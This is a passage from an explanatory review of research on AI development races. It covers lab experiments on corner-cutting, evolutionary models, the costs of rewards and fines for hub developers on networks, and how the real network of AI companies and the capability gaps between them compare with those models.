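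Still, surprisingly, people facing a 90 per cent maximum risk were unsafe more than half the time. Part of the attraction may be that a single unsafe move carries little risk. In a nine-round race in this treatment, the risk from one unsafe move is 10 per cent, and that move is enough to finish half a step ahead of a rival who is always safe. It raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

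People acted unsafely more often in the 10 per cent treatment than in the other two, and both differences are significant in simple tests. One caption in the paper reverses this, but the averages are clear. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment later, after people's behaviour had differed from their original model. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its participants, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. The differences are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and allow for partners influencing each other.

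### The rival's last move and the gap

The remaining results are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the planned tests had failed. They used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an unsafe move depended on the previous round, the gap between the players and the player's first move of the race.

In the fullest version, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For players who had just been safe themselves and were about level with their rival, this means the odds of an unsafe move were 83 per cent higher after a rival's unsafe move than after a safe one ($e^{0.607} \approx 1.83$). A player who would be unsafe half the time after a rival's safe move would be unsafe about 65 per cent of the time after an unsafe one. For those who had just been unsafe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 2.7.

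The size of this effect is less certain than the p-value suggests. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). A person inclined to cut corners may provoke their rival into doing the same, which makes it hard to tell who is responding to whom. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal.

The evidence on position is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step ahead multiplied a player's odds of an unsafe move by 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), and each step behind raised them by about a third. Without the player's first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). The registered regression gives −0.286 (p = 0.064). These estimates are similar in size, but the result is exploratory and close to the usual significance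 cut-off, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The effect of a lead also reverses after a player's own unsafe move. The interaction between that move and the lead has a coefficient of 0.466 (p = 0.011), which more than cancels the −0.296. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of a lead after each possible round.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of each step of lead on the odds of an unsafe move |
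|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | × 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | × 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | × 1.23 |

Leaders who had just been safe tended to stay safe, while leaders who had just been unsafe, if anything, tended to stay unsafe. In the version without interactions, which averages over all four cases, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, but not significantly.

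This is partly because of how the race works. Both players make the same number of moves, so the player in front has always played unsafe more often. Falling behind might make people less careful than they were before, but the loser cannot have cut more corners than the winner over the whole race.

The same feature makes the effect of position hard to measure. People who habitually cut corners get ahead and keep cutting them, which could hide the effect of other players' fear of falling behind. A player's first move is a rough guide to such habits. Controlling for it makes the estimated effect of a lead on corner-cutting after both players have played safe more negative, as one would expect if habits were hiding part of that effect.

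### When losers face no risk

Under the rules, players who expected to lose also had a special reason to be unsafe. An unsafe move always earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in that round, and a loser could not suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to win could collect the extra points without risk. For a leader in a nine-round race with a 60 per cent maximum risk, one more unsafe move raised the risk of a setback by almost 7 percentage points. The added risk reduced the leader's score by about 7 points on average, while the move gained only 1.4.

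People were more willing to be unsafe when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret this as fear of falling behind, but people who had given up on winning would behave the same way. In Han and colleagues' game, by contrast, an unsafe developer risks a disaster even if it loses the race.

Each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment also can't show whether people would take more care if their rival might suffer too, or whether a player who had fallen behind would risk a disaster that hurt everyone.

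### Fitting an evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of their race with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move. One of the copying strategies starts safe, like the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' game. The other starts unsafe. Earlier models of AI races usually left this strategy out, although many participants began unsafe and then responded to their rival. The model has a well-mixed population of 100, the usual imitation rule and occasional random switches of strategy.

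With strong selection ($\beta = 2$), the always-unsafe strategy dominates when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the copier that starts unsafe at 60 per cent, and the copier that starts safe at 90 per cent. The always-safe strategy does badly throughout because a rival can beat it with one unsafe move.

When the risk is 90 per cent, the copier that starts safe does well partly because it loses to a rival who is always unsafe. It stays half a step behind and so never faces the risk. It earns about 17 points in a nine-round race, while two always-unsafe players racing each other can expect 6.8 each.

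At 90 per cent, strong selection therefore predicts almost no unsafe behaviour, but people were unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The best fit has much weaker selection, $\beta = 0.01$, and a 5 per cent rate of random switching. Fernández Domingos and Han set the switching rate instead of estimating it.

This $\beta$ is a tenth of the value Han and colleagues mostly used and a hundredth of the value in Cimpeanu and colleagues' network simulations, even though payoffs in their short races are at least as large as these. If real developers were as erratic as the fitted model, safe hubs would influence their neighbours much less reliably than in those simulations.

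However, the fit is weak evidence about whether developers are that erratic. Each participant ran one race against one rival and never saw how other pairs had done, so nobody could imitate a successful stranger or follow a hub. The low $\beta$ shows only that behaviour varied less with payoffs than strong selection would predict.

The fit is fairly easy to achieve, even if the model is only meant to describe behaviour. A population with equal numbers of all four strategies would act unsafely exactly half the time, whatever the risk. Very weak selection keeps the model close to that mixture, and the observed figures of 56 to 64 per cent are not far from half. The model also leaves out the distance between the players, so its fit is no evidence that falling behind matters.

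### Gambling, giving up and keeping up

Other experiments give clearer evidence that people who are behind take more risk, at least when a gamble is their only way to catch up. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put Norwegian students into groups of three for nine rounds. In each round, students received 100 units and chose how much to stake on a lottery that lost two times out of three. Only the group member with the most money at the end won the prize. When students saw the results after every round, those behind staked an average of 68.2 units and those ahead staked 47.2.

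Players usually lose the lottery, so those who habitually stake a lot tend to fall behind, which makes trailing players look more reckless. This distortion runs in the opposite direction from the one in the AI race. Eriksen and Kvaløy reduced it by controlling for each student's previous stake, and still found that leaders staked about 41 units less. The result was less consistent when students had to fix their stakes for three rounds at a time. Those behind staked more in the last three rounds, but not in the middle three.

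How much risk people take also depends on what they know about their competitors. In *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016) had people guess which of two colours was more common among 15 cards. Turning over fewer cards before guessing was riskier but left more cards for later guesses. Participants who knew nothing about the others in their group took less risk when their pay depended on beating them than when it depended only on their own score. When participants could see the others' choices and scores, competition made them take more risk. They also took more risk as the gaps between their own score and the others' scores grew, but they didn't imitate each other's strategies.

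Field studies have found mixed results. Brookins and colleagues cite one in which mutual fund managers took more risk after a poor first half of the year, and another in which the managers who were ahead took more.

According to *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010), how much risk two competitors take depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the results of their gambles are linked. If the gambles tend to succeed or fail together, the leader can protect its position by taking the same gamble as its rival. The same is true of speed in the AI race, because an unsafe move always gains 1.5 steps. A leader who matches a rival's unsafe move keeps its whole lead, so matching may be a way to stay ahead as well as a form of retaliation.

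People who fall behind can also give up. In the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 participants competed in pairs to reach a knowledge target, choosing in each round whether to invest nothing, a little or a lot. Some races gave one player a head start, and participants took turns at being ahead and behind. On a scale from 0 to 2, average investment in the longer races was 1.65 when players were level, 1.47 when they were ahead and 0.84 when they were behind. Those who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. An earlier patent-race experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), found less difference, with leaders investing no more than followers who were not far behind.

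Catching up in a patent race costs money, whereas an unsafe move in the AI race immediately earns more than a safe one. A trailing AI company may face both situations, because it can save money by testing less but has to spend heavily to match the leader's computing power. Whether it gambles or gives up could depend on which would do more to close the gap, less testing or more computing power.

Close competition can also increase risk-taking among people who are not far behind. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studied professional biathletes, who can take risks that immediately improve their performance but may lead to a large loss. The athletes took more risk when they had more competitors and the competition was closer. This fits the formal models in which a close rival puts pressure on the leader.

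None of the laboratory races tests a lasting difference in capability. Fernández Domingos and Han started everyone level, so a player who fell behind could catch up by making more unsafe moves than the rival, if the race lasted long enough. Kassab and Xie gave some players a head start, but both players could then advance equally fast. A developer with fewer skilled engineers or less computing power might stay behind however many precautions it skipped. An experiment could reproduce this by letting one player move farther than the other with each safe step. Varying the difference would show when the slower player gambles and when it gives up.

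## What targeted incentives cost and when they backfire

In the AI race simulations, commitment costs nothing, but a regulator or funder would usually have to pay for safe conduct. It therefore matters whether paying or fining hubs is the cheapest way to spread safe conduct. Researchers have studied this question mostly in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

In the usual set-up, an outside body adds an amount $\theta$ to the payoffs of chosen cooperators after each round, and players compare the resulting payoffs when deciding whom to copy. The body wants the most cooperation for the least total spending, which is $\theta$ times the number of recipients, summed over all rounds. It can't change anyone's strategy directly. Players copy whatever has earned the most so far, so the prospect of a future payment doesn't lead a defector to switch.

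### Selective payments on a lattice

When everyone has the same number of neighbours, targeting incentives saves a lot of money. *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice with four neighbours each. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns $b = 1.8$ from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours.

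The payment must be large enough to convert the last defectors. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns $4b = 7.2$, while each of those cooperators has three cooperating neighbours and earns $3 + \theta$. The defector therefore switches only if $\theta$ is above $4b - 3$, or 4.2. With smaller payments, isolated defectors survive or the population cycles.

Paying only cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour requires a slightly larger payment to each, $4b - 2$ or 5.2, because a cooperator may have two defecting neighbours and earn only $2 + \theta$. But the total cost is much smaller. As cooperation spreads, fewer cooperators have a defecting neighbour, whereas paying all cooperators means paying each new one too. In one example with noisy copying and a payment of 3, both rules led to full cooperation, but the selective rule cost about 220,000 in total and paying all cooperators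 cost 2.1 million.

Han and colleagues also tested paying all cooperators until cooperation reached a target. This worked only when the target was above about 85 per cent. With lower targets, cooperation fell after the payments stopped, and the funder had to start paying again.

### Three rules for networks with hubs

In *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023) tested whether selective payments work as well when some players have far more links than others. They used the same payoffs on the two kinds of scale-free network from the AI race simulations, one with low clustering and one with high clustering. They ran simulations with 5,000 players who copied their highest-earning neighbour, and with 2,000 players who compared themselves with a random neighbour and occasionally made mistakes. Half the players started as cooperators, and each player's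 payoffs were summed over its links.

| Rule | Who receives $\theta$ | What the body must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | All cooperators, while their share of the population is at or below a threshold | The share of cooperators in the population |
| Cooperation among neighbours | Cooperators whose share of cooperating neighbours is at or below a threshold | Behaviour in every neighbourhood |
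| Degree | Cooperators whose number of links is above a threshold | Each player's links |

The simulations leave out the cost of collecting this information. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that the number of links is often easy to observe, which favours the degree rule. But every rule requires the body to know who is cooperating. In the case of AI developers, the body would have to inspect their safety practices before paying them.

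### How small rewards feed defectors

On the networks with low clustering, modest payments to many cooperators often left fewer cooperators than no payments. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes this to payments that are too small for cooperators to convert the defectors around them, but large enough to stop those defectors from taking over the neighbourhood and running out of cooperators to exploit.

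A small invented example shows how this can happen when players copy their highest-earning neighbour. A defecting hub has seven cooperating neighbours and earns $7 \times 1.8 = 12.6$. Six are small players whose only other link is to hub A, a cooperator that earns 11. The seventh is hub B, which earns 9. B keeps cooperating throughout because it is also linked to a much richer cooperator. The outside body pays $\theta$ to every cooperator.

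| Payment, $\theta$ | Defecting hub earns | Hub A earns | Hub B earns | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 11 | 9 | The small players copy the defecting hub, which then loses its income |
| 2 | 12.6 | 13 | 11 | The small players copy hub A and keep cooperating, so the defecting hub keeps its income |
| 4 | 12.6 | 15 | 13 | The defecting hub copies hub B and cooperates |

Without payments, the six small players defect and the defecting hub's income falls to the 1.8 it gets from B. B now earns more, so the hub copies it and cooperates. The small players also go back to cooperating, because A still earns 5 from its other neighbours. Two rounds after the small players began defecting, everyone in the example is cooperating.

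With a payment of 2, A earns slightly more than the defecting hub, so the small players never defect. They still earn 3 each, and the hub still earns 12.6 by exploiting them and B. The hub keeps defecting because none of its neighbors earns enough for it to copy. The body therefore pays every round to keep the small players cooperating while the hub exploits them, and other cooperators with no richer neighbor to copy could follow the hub and defect. Any payment between 1.6 and 3.6 has this effect.

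In the full simulations, defectors often went through cycles, growing in number at the expense of subsidised cooperators, collapsing and then growing again. Some of these cycles eventually ended in full cooperation, but only after about 250 generations of payments. When Cimpeanu and colleagues tested noisier copying for the 2023 paper, it spread the problem to highly clustered networks, where small payments had been safe under best-neighbour copying. In 2019 they had expected noisier copying to make such cycles rarer.

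The rule based on neighbours' cooperation could produce very high cooperation at the lowest cost under noisy copying, but it did more harm than the other rules when the payment or threshold was badly chosen. The best threshold depended on the network. On the lattice, it was worth supporting cooperators with a single defecting neighbour, while on scale-free networks the cheapest approach was to support those whose neighbours mostly defected.

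### Are hubs good recipients?

Paying only the best-connected cooperators achieved little unless the payments were extremely large. Hubs already earn so much that a modest bonus rarely changes which of them earns more. Suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are linked, and each has 50 other neighbours, all cooperators. The cooperating hub earns 50 and the defecting hub earns 91.8, so the cooperating hub would need a bonus of more than 41.8 a round before the other copied it. On the lattice, a payment of 4.2 was enough to convert any lone defector.

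Payments to hubs can also miss the players who need them. On networks with low clustering, most hubs cooperated without help, and the remaining defectors were in parts of the network with few links, which money for hubs didn't reach. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that ignoring players with few links often made the spending futile on both kinds of network.

The two versions of the study differ on whether the degree rule can reduce cooperation. The 2023 paper reports that it never did, while the 2019 paper found that it could on networks with low clustering, when the degree threshold was low and payments were small or medium. The 2019 finding seems more plausible, since a very low threshold means paying almost every cooperator, which can backfire.

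Combining the degree and neighbour rules, so that the least connected players received nothing, reduced spending and avoided the harm when players copied their best neighbour. The 2023 paper describes the excluded players as the bottom 5 per cent. But if its threshold of 0.05 means one twentieth of the largest hub's links, as the 2019 definition implies, the combined rule excludes far more players. On a network whose largest hub has 140 links, about nine players in ten have fewer than seven. The saving might therefore come from concentrating payments on a fairly small group of well-connected players, which doesn't fit easily with the conclusion about ignoring the others.

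Under noisy copying, the cheapest scheme for reaching a given level of cooperation cost at most a tenth as much on highly clustered networks as on those with low clustering. Part of this gap probably exists because the highly clustered networks already had more cooperation without incentives, so a body aiming for 90 per cent cooperation had a smaller increase to pay for.

### Dividing a fixed budget by degree

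A government may have a fixed budget to divide rather than a bill to minimise. In Chen and Perc's shared-project game, each project has its own pool of money for rewards or fines. For a project run by player $x$, who has $k_x$ links, the pool is $(k_x + 1)\delta$, or $\delta$ per member. A cooperating member $y$ receives

$$\frac{k_y^{\alpha}}{\sum_z k_z^{\alpha}}\,(k_x+1)\,\delta,$$

where the sum covers all cooperators in the project. At $\alpha = 0$ every cooperator gets the same amount. Hubs get more when $\alpha$ is positive and less when it is negative. For fines, the same formula divides the pool among defectors.

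In an example project with five members, three cooperate. One of the three has 16 links and the other two have 2 each. With $\delta = 0.5$, the pool is 2.5.

| Cooperator | Reward at $\alpha = -1$ | Reward at $\alpha = 0$ | Reward at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with 16 links | 0.15 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Each player with 2 links | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Each cooperator contributes 1, the project multiplies contributions by $r$, and all five members share the proceeds equally. A contributor gets back $r/5$ from its own contribution, so its net cost is $1 - r/5$. At $r = 1$ the cost is 0.8, so equal rewards of 0.83 cover it for everyone. Favouring either the hub or the small players leaves the others with rewards that don't cover their cost. In the simulations, equal shares also worked best with these values of $r$ and $\delta$.

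At $r = 2$ and $\delta = 0.3$, contributing costs 0.6 and the pool is 1.5. Equal shares now give each cooperator only 0.5, which is less than the cost. With $\alpha = 1$, the hub gets 1.2, enough to make cooperating worthwhile for it, while each small player gets 0.15. Chen and Perc found that favouring hubs was best in this case. Cooperating hubs did well, and because projects were productive enough for small cooperators to keep up with small defectors, cooperation spread from the hubs to everyone else.

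Favouring hubs thus works best when cooperation already has a good chance. When the dilemma is strong and funds are middling, equal shares are better, and if funds are very scarce no division helps. With plentiful funds, favouring hubs can work even in a strong dilemma. (At $r = 1$ a project only returns what its members put in, so there the rewards buy cooperation that creates nothing of value.)

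Equal shares within each project still give hubs more in total. The hub with 16 links can collect from 17 pools, while a player with 2 links can collect from only 3. Paying each company the same amount would be more equal than the $\alpha = 0$ case.

These results for rewards hold whether players compare summed or averaged payoffs. For fines, averaging reverses the advice to be harsher on hubs, but only at $r = 3$ and in a narrow range of budgets. Harsh fines for hubs can also fail with summed payoffs if projects are unproductive. Cooperating hubs then lose money on their many contributions, and defecting hubs lose it to fines. The fines mostly miss small defectors, who become the most successful players and spread defection to the rest.

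### Rewards, fines and timing

In *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked out how large an incentive should be and whether it should change as cooperation spreads. They studied networks where everyone has $k$ neighbours and payoffs affect copying only weakly. A cooperator gives up $c$ to give each neighbour $b$, and the outside body either pays the cooperator $\mu$ for each interaction or fines a defector the same amount.

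Under death-birth updating, cooperation spreads if the incentive $\mu$ exceeds $\mu_0 = c - b/k$, which extends the benefit-cost rule to include incentives. The cheapest incentive is twice this minimum and stays constant throughout. If $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $k = 4$, the minimum is 0.25 and the cheapest incentive is 0.5.

The factor of two comes from a trade-off between size and duration. Cooperation grows at a speed proportional to $\mu - \mu_0$, so a larger incentive reaches the target sooner. Wang and colleagues measure cost by the square of spending in each period, which makes the total proportional to

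$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu - \mu_0}.$$

This is smallest at $\mu = 2\mu_0$. If cost were the amount of money spent, the total would be proportional to $\mu/(\mu - \mu_0)$, which keeps falling as $\mu$ rises, so the cheapest policy would be to pay as much as possible for a short time. The advice to pay twice the minimum therefore applies only if large payments are disproportionately hard to fund.

Fines are usually cheaper than rewards in this model because, as cooperation spreads, there are fewer defectors to fine and more cooperators to reward. According to the model's formulas, going from 50 to 99 per cent cooperation costs about 18 times as much with rewards as with fines. Rewards are cheaper only if the initial share of cooperators is smaller than the share of defectors the body will accept at the end, for example when almost no one cooperates at first.

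Simulations on scale-free networks agreed with these results, and *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (2023) reports similar agreement for mixtures of rewards and fines. Neither study reports the kind of backfiring that Cimpeanu and colleagues found, probably because Wang and colleagues assume very weak selection, so even a rich defecting hub has only slightly more influence than anyone else. They also apply the same incentive to every interaction, so their results don't show whether to single out hubs.

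Fines may be less attractive when joining a scheme is voluntary. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) modelled firms that choose between two technologies and do best if they pick different ones. Before choosing, firms can sign an agreement to coordinate. For the same budget, rewarding firms that kept the agreement produced more coordination than fining those that broke it, and the advantage was clearest with small budgets. When one technology was much more profitable, coordination fell as more of the budget went to rewarding firms for signing rather than for complying. The population was well-mixed, but the results are relevant to voluntary safety pledges, which companies can sign and then ignore.

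### Cooperation at any price

The cheapest way to reach a target isn't always the best for the population. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates payments by the population's total payoff minus the outside body's spending. On a lattice, the payment that maximised this measure often differed from the cheapest one that reached a similar level of cooperation. A somewhat larger payment could raise the total payoff by more than the extra spending.

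The effect of an incentive can depend on what its recipients do as well as how many connections they have. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) includes cooperators who reward other cooperators or punish defectors. In one setting, paying ordinary cooperators did no better than having no institution, and supporting the punishers did better than supporting the rewarders. In another, when only the punishers received support, they coexisted with defectors. For AI, the comparable recipients might be developers who help enforce safety standards, for instance by refusing to supply careless firms.

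### Buying safety in an AI race

These results don't necessarily contradict the AI race simulations in which committed hubs made short races much safer, because those simulations assume that the hubs are safe. A body that pays for cooperation can support only hubs that already cooperate, and a hub may still stop cooperating if the payment is too small. Hubs can therefore be very influential and still be expensive to pay. The games also differ, so the costs in one don't carry over directly to the other.

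Nobody seems to have published what such payments would cost in an AI race on a network with hubs. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that its authors have studied cost-efficient interventions in AI safety and in populations on scale-free networks, but it gives no such figure. The AI race simulations gave some committed developers extra money but did not total the cost or examine whether the money could have replaced the commitment.

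In a rough calculation for the short race with a disaster probability of 0.5, a safe hub with ten unsafe neighbours earns 18 a round and each neighbour earns 75.6. If a funder paid the hub 65 a round, it would earn 83, and the neighbours would start to copy it. Once two of them were safe, the hub would earn 116.4 without help and the payments could stop. If the neighbours reacted quickly, the funder would spend less than one prize, which is worth 100 a round to a safe winner.

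Keeping the followers safe could cost much more. A follower that also races an unsafe developer would earn 52.8 a round while that rival earned 75.6, so it would need at least 23 more a round to catch up. For 100 such followers, that would be at least 2,300 a round until their rivals also became safe.

Small payments might also backfire in the AI race. An unsafe hub earns 75.6 from each safe neighbour and 38.25 from each unsafe one, so a subsidy that keeps a neighbour safe nearly doubles what the hub earns from it. The effect should be weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defecting hub earns nothing from neighbours who have copied it. In the AI race, an unsafe hub still earns about half as much once all its neighbours are unsafe, so withholding the subsidy would weaken it less.

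A company that thinks ahead would be harder to keep safe than one that only imitates. In the model, once all ten neighbours are safe, an imitating hub has nobody more successful to copy, so it needs no further payment. But a hub that worked out its own options would still be tempted to exploit its neighbours, because it would earn 756 a round instead of the 510 it gets by staying safe. A funder would have to offer it the difference of 246 a round indefinitely, or a regulator would have to impose an expected penalty of the same size. Cimpeanu and colleagues also leave out recipients who change their behaviour to qualify for payments. An AI developer could present ordinary testing as an extra precaution, and the funder would then be paying for safety it already had.

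## What the real network of AI developers looks like

In the AI race simulations, developers race and copy the same rivals. Real companies have many kinds of tie, and most involve only racing, only copying or neither. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure what the real network looks like, but they expect connections to be very unequally distributed because earlier research found this in networks of innovation and collaboration. However, companies that collaborate aren't necessarily rivals.

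### Chips, models, money and customers

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped ties between AI organisations. They searched Google for deals and partnerships involving 36 developers of large models, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract the ties from the news articles, press releases and company blogs they found. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. This total counts a tie again each time it reappears in a later month.

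The table shows how unevenly each kind of tie is spread across companies. For investment, the best-connected organisations are those with the most ties in the first half of 2026. For the other kinds of tie, the best-connected are those with the most links outside their own cluster of the network. The last column is a judgement about what the companies do, which the map doesn't record.

| Subject of the tie | Best-connected organisations | Share of ties held by the top tenth of companies | Do the linked companies race each other? |
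|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft, Google | 85.5% | Rarely |
| Models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 84.6% | Sometimes |
| Investment | Anthropic, NVIDIA, OpenAI | 72.8% | Sometimes |
| Data | Google, OpenAI, Snowflake | 71.1% | Sometimes |

The most connected tenth of companies hold 80 per cent of all ties between companies. In a Barabási–Albert network with an average of four links, the figure is about 36 per cent, so the real network looks far more unequal than the simulated ones.

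Some of that difference comes from the method. Cen and colleagues searched for ties involving 36 chosen developers. If every tie they found included one of the 36, those developers would account for at least half of all tie ends while making up about 1 per cent of the companies, whatever the real network looked like. Counting ties by month increases the difference, because the press keeps writing about the same famous pairs (Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months). Cen and colleagues warn that their choice of starting companies skews the rankings and that English-language searches miss a lot.

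They also conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their three measures support this. But the third, the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration, has risen, which suggests that concentration is falling.

Chip and cloud suppliers are hubs on this map, but most are not racers. Cen and colleagues rank organisations by how much they supply to others, and the chip manufacturer TSMC comes first, followed by other chip and data-centre companies. TSMC sells to both careful and careless developers, and has no race strategy for them to copy. It could still influence them by refusing to supply them or by attaching conditions, but the imitation models leave out this kind of power.

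Google is harder to classify because it trains its own models, sells computing power to rivals and owns part of one of them. The map links it to Anthropic in 44 of the 48 months, and in 40 of those months the links include an investment. A company that owns part of its rival loses less if the rival wins, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model would weaken its incentive to cut corners on safety.

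The published rankings exclude ties that concern talent, so they don't show which companies would be the hubs for staff who change jobs.

The rankings also exclude competition, the most important tie in the race model. Customer surveys provide a little information about it. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a Mozilla finding that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57 per cent used open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. At least 30 per cent therefore use both, so developers of closed and open-weight models share many customers.

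The most successful competitor depends on how success is measured. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek took first place on OpenRouter in August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there that month were open-weight. But Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites an earlier finding that closed providers took 96 per cent of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025. A start-up that copies the most successful competitor might therefore follow DeepSeek if it judges success by number of users, but would probably follow a closed developer if it judges by revenue.

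### Fewer than ten at the frontier

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and nearly all of them compete with one another. If there are eight and every pair competes, each has seven rivals and none is a hub. Even if three of the 28 pairs shared no market, the average would be 6.25 rivals and the maximum would still be seven. In the simulated networks, developers have four rivals on average, but the largest hub can have 70 or more.

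A network of eight developers with four to seven links each can't meaningfully follow a power law, which requires link counts ranging from a few to dozens or hundreds. It is close to a complete graph (a well-mixed population), where the benefit of unequal connections disappears.

Being few makes safety slightly harder to establish. A developer can't race itself, so if four of the eight are safe, each of them faces three safe rivals and four unsafe ones. Each unsafe developer faces four safe rivals and three unsafe ones. In a short race only the prizes matter. The safe developer collects three halves of a prize, or 1.5. The unsafe one collects four whole prizes and three halves, or 5.5, multiplied by $s(1-p_r)$ for its speed and risk. Safety earns more when

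$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1.5}{5.5\,s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.82, compared with 0.78 in a large population. If all eight developers race for a single prize, the formula for group races gives a threshold of 0.97.

### The thousands of firms around them

One reply is that the eight frontier developers are only the centre of a much larger network. Thousands of firms build on their models or imitate them, and the map includes 1,204 companies with ties that concern models. Most of these companies have few ties and a few have many, even allowing for the bias in the search. On this view, the eight are the hubs, and the links between them help because hubs in the simulations can convert one another.

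The payoffs show how much this could matter. Let each of the eight also race $n$ smaller firms that have copied it and have no other rivals. Each of those races is worth another half prize to a safe hub, and half a prize times $s(1-p_r)$ to an unsafe one. With four safe hubs and four unsafe ones, the safe hubs earn more when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{n+3}{(n+11)\,s}.$$

With ten followers each, the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.59, and with a hundred it falls to 0.38.

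This only works if the followers race against the hub. Most firms that build on a frontier model are customers of its developer, and what they pay doesn't depend on whether they have copied the developer's safety practices. Their payments add the same amount to a hub's income whether it is safe or unsafe, so they cancel out of the comparison and the threshold goes back to 0.82. Customers could change this by leaving unsafe suppliers. Han, Leibo and colleagues point out that models of AI development mostly leave out users' trust and their choices of which systems to adopt.

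Some companies are both customers and rivals of another developer. On Cen and colleagues' map, IBM rents OpenAI's models for clients who need a larger model than IBM's own, and ByteDance licenses OpenAI's models from Microsoft while also developing its own. The benefit from hubs in the real network therefore depends on how common this overlap is, which nobody seems to have measured.

Customers can also receive a safety practice without copying it. A developer can keep its safeguards in place when a company rents its model over the internet, but a company that downloads an open-weight model can remove the safeguards. The number of firms that depend on a developer is therefore a poor guide to how many will end up with its precautions.

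### How large the capability gaps are

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a mid-2026 account of the same data, the leader had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

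These figures are for models, so the lead can pass between two models from the same company. By Epoch AI's scores, an OpenAI model led for most of the period from August 2025 to March 2026, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for about three weeks. The companies' positions are therefore somewhat more stable than the 17 changes suggest.

The margins are tiny, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 161.0. This difference is well within the uncertainty of either score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its own index in September, Anthropic came first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

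Open-weight developers have stayed behind more consistently. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In an earlier measurement, the gap was three months, or 7 points. At 2 points a month, the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 equals less than a week of progress.

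Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with what is tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, looked only at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A month later, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, as The Decoder reported.

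The gap hasn't shrunk steadily either. Mozilla's figures show closed models 8 percentage points ahead of open-weight ones in January 2024, almost level in February 2025 and 3.3 points ahead by mid-2026. The best open-weight models also need far more hardware than most companies have. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 points below.

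The "trailing developer" in models of leaders and followers can therefore be in either of two situations. Companies at the top trail each other by days or weeks and often swap places, while open-weight developers are usually months behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose nearest rival is only days or weeks behind can exercise very little caution without losing its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses would wait only briefly for such a rival to catch up. These scores come from AI models that companies have made available for testing, so a company's internal lead could be larger.

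### Do safety practices spread by copying?

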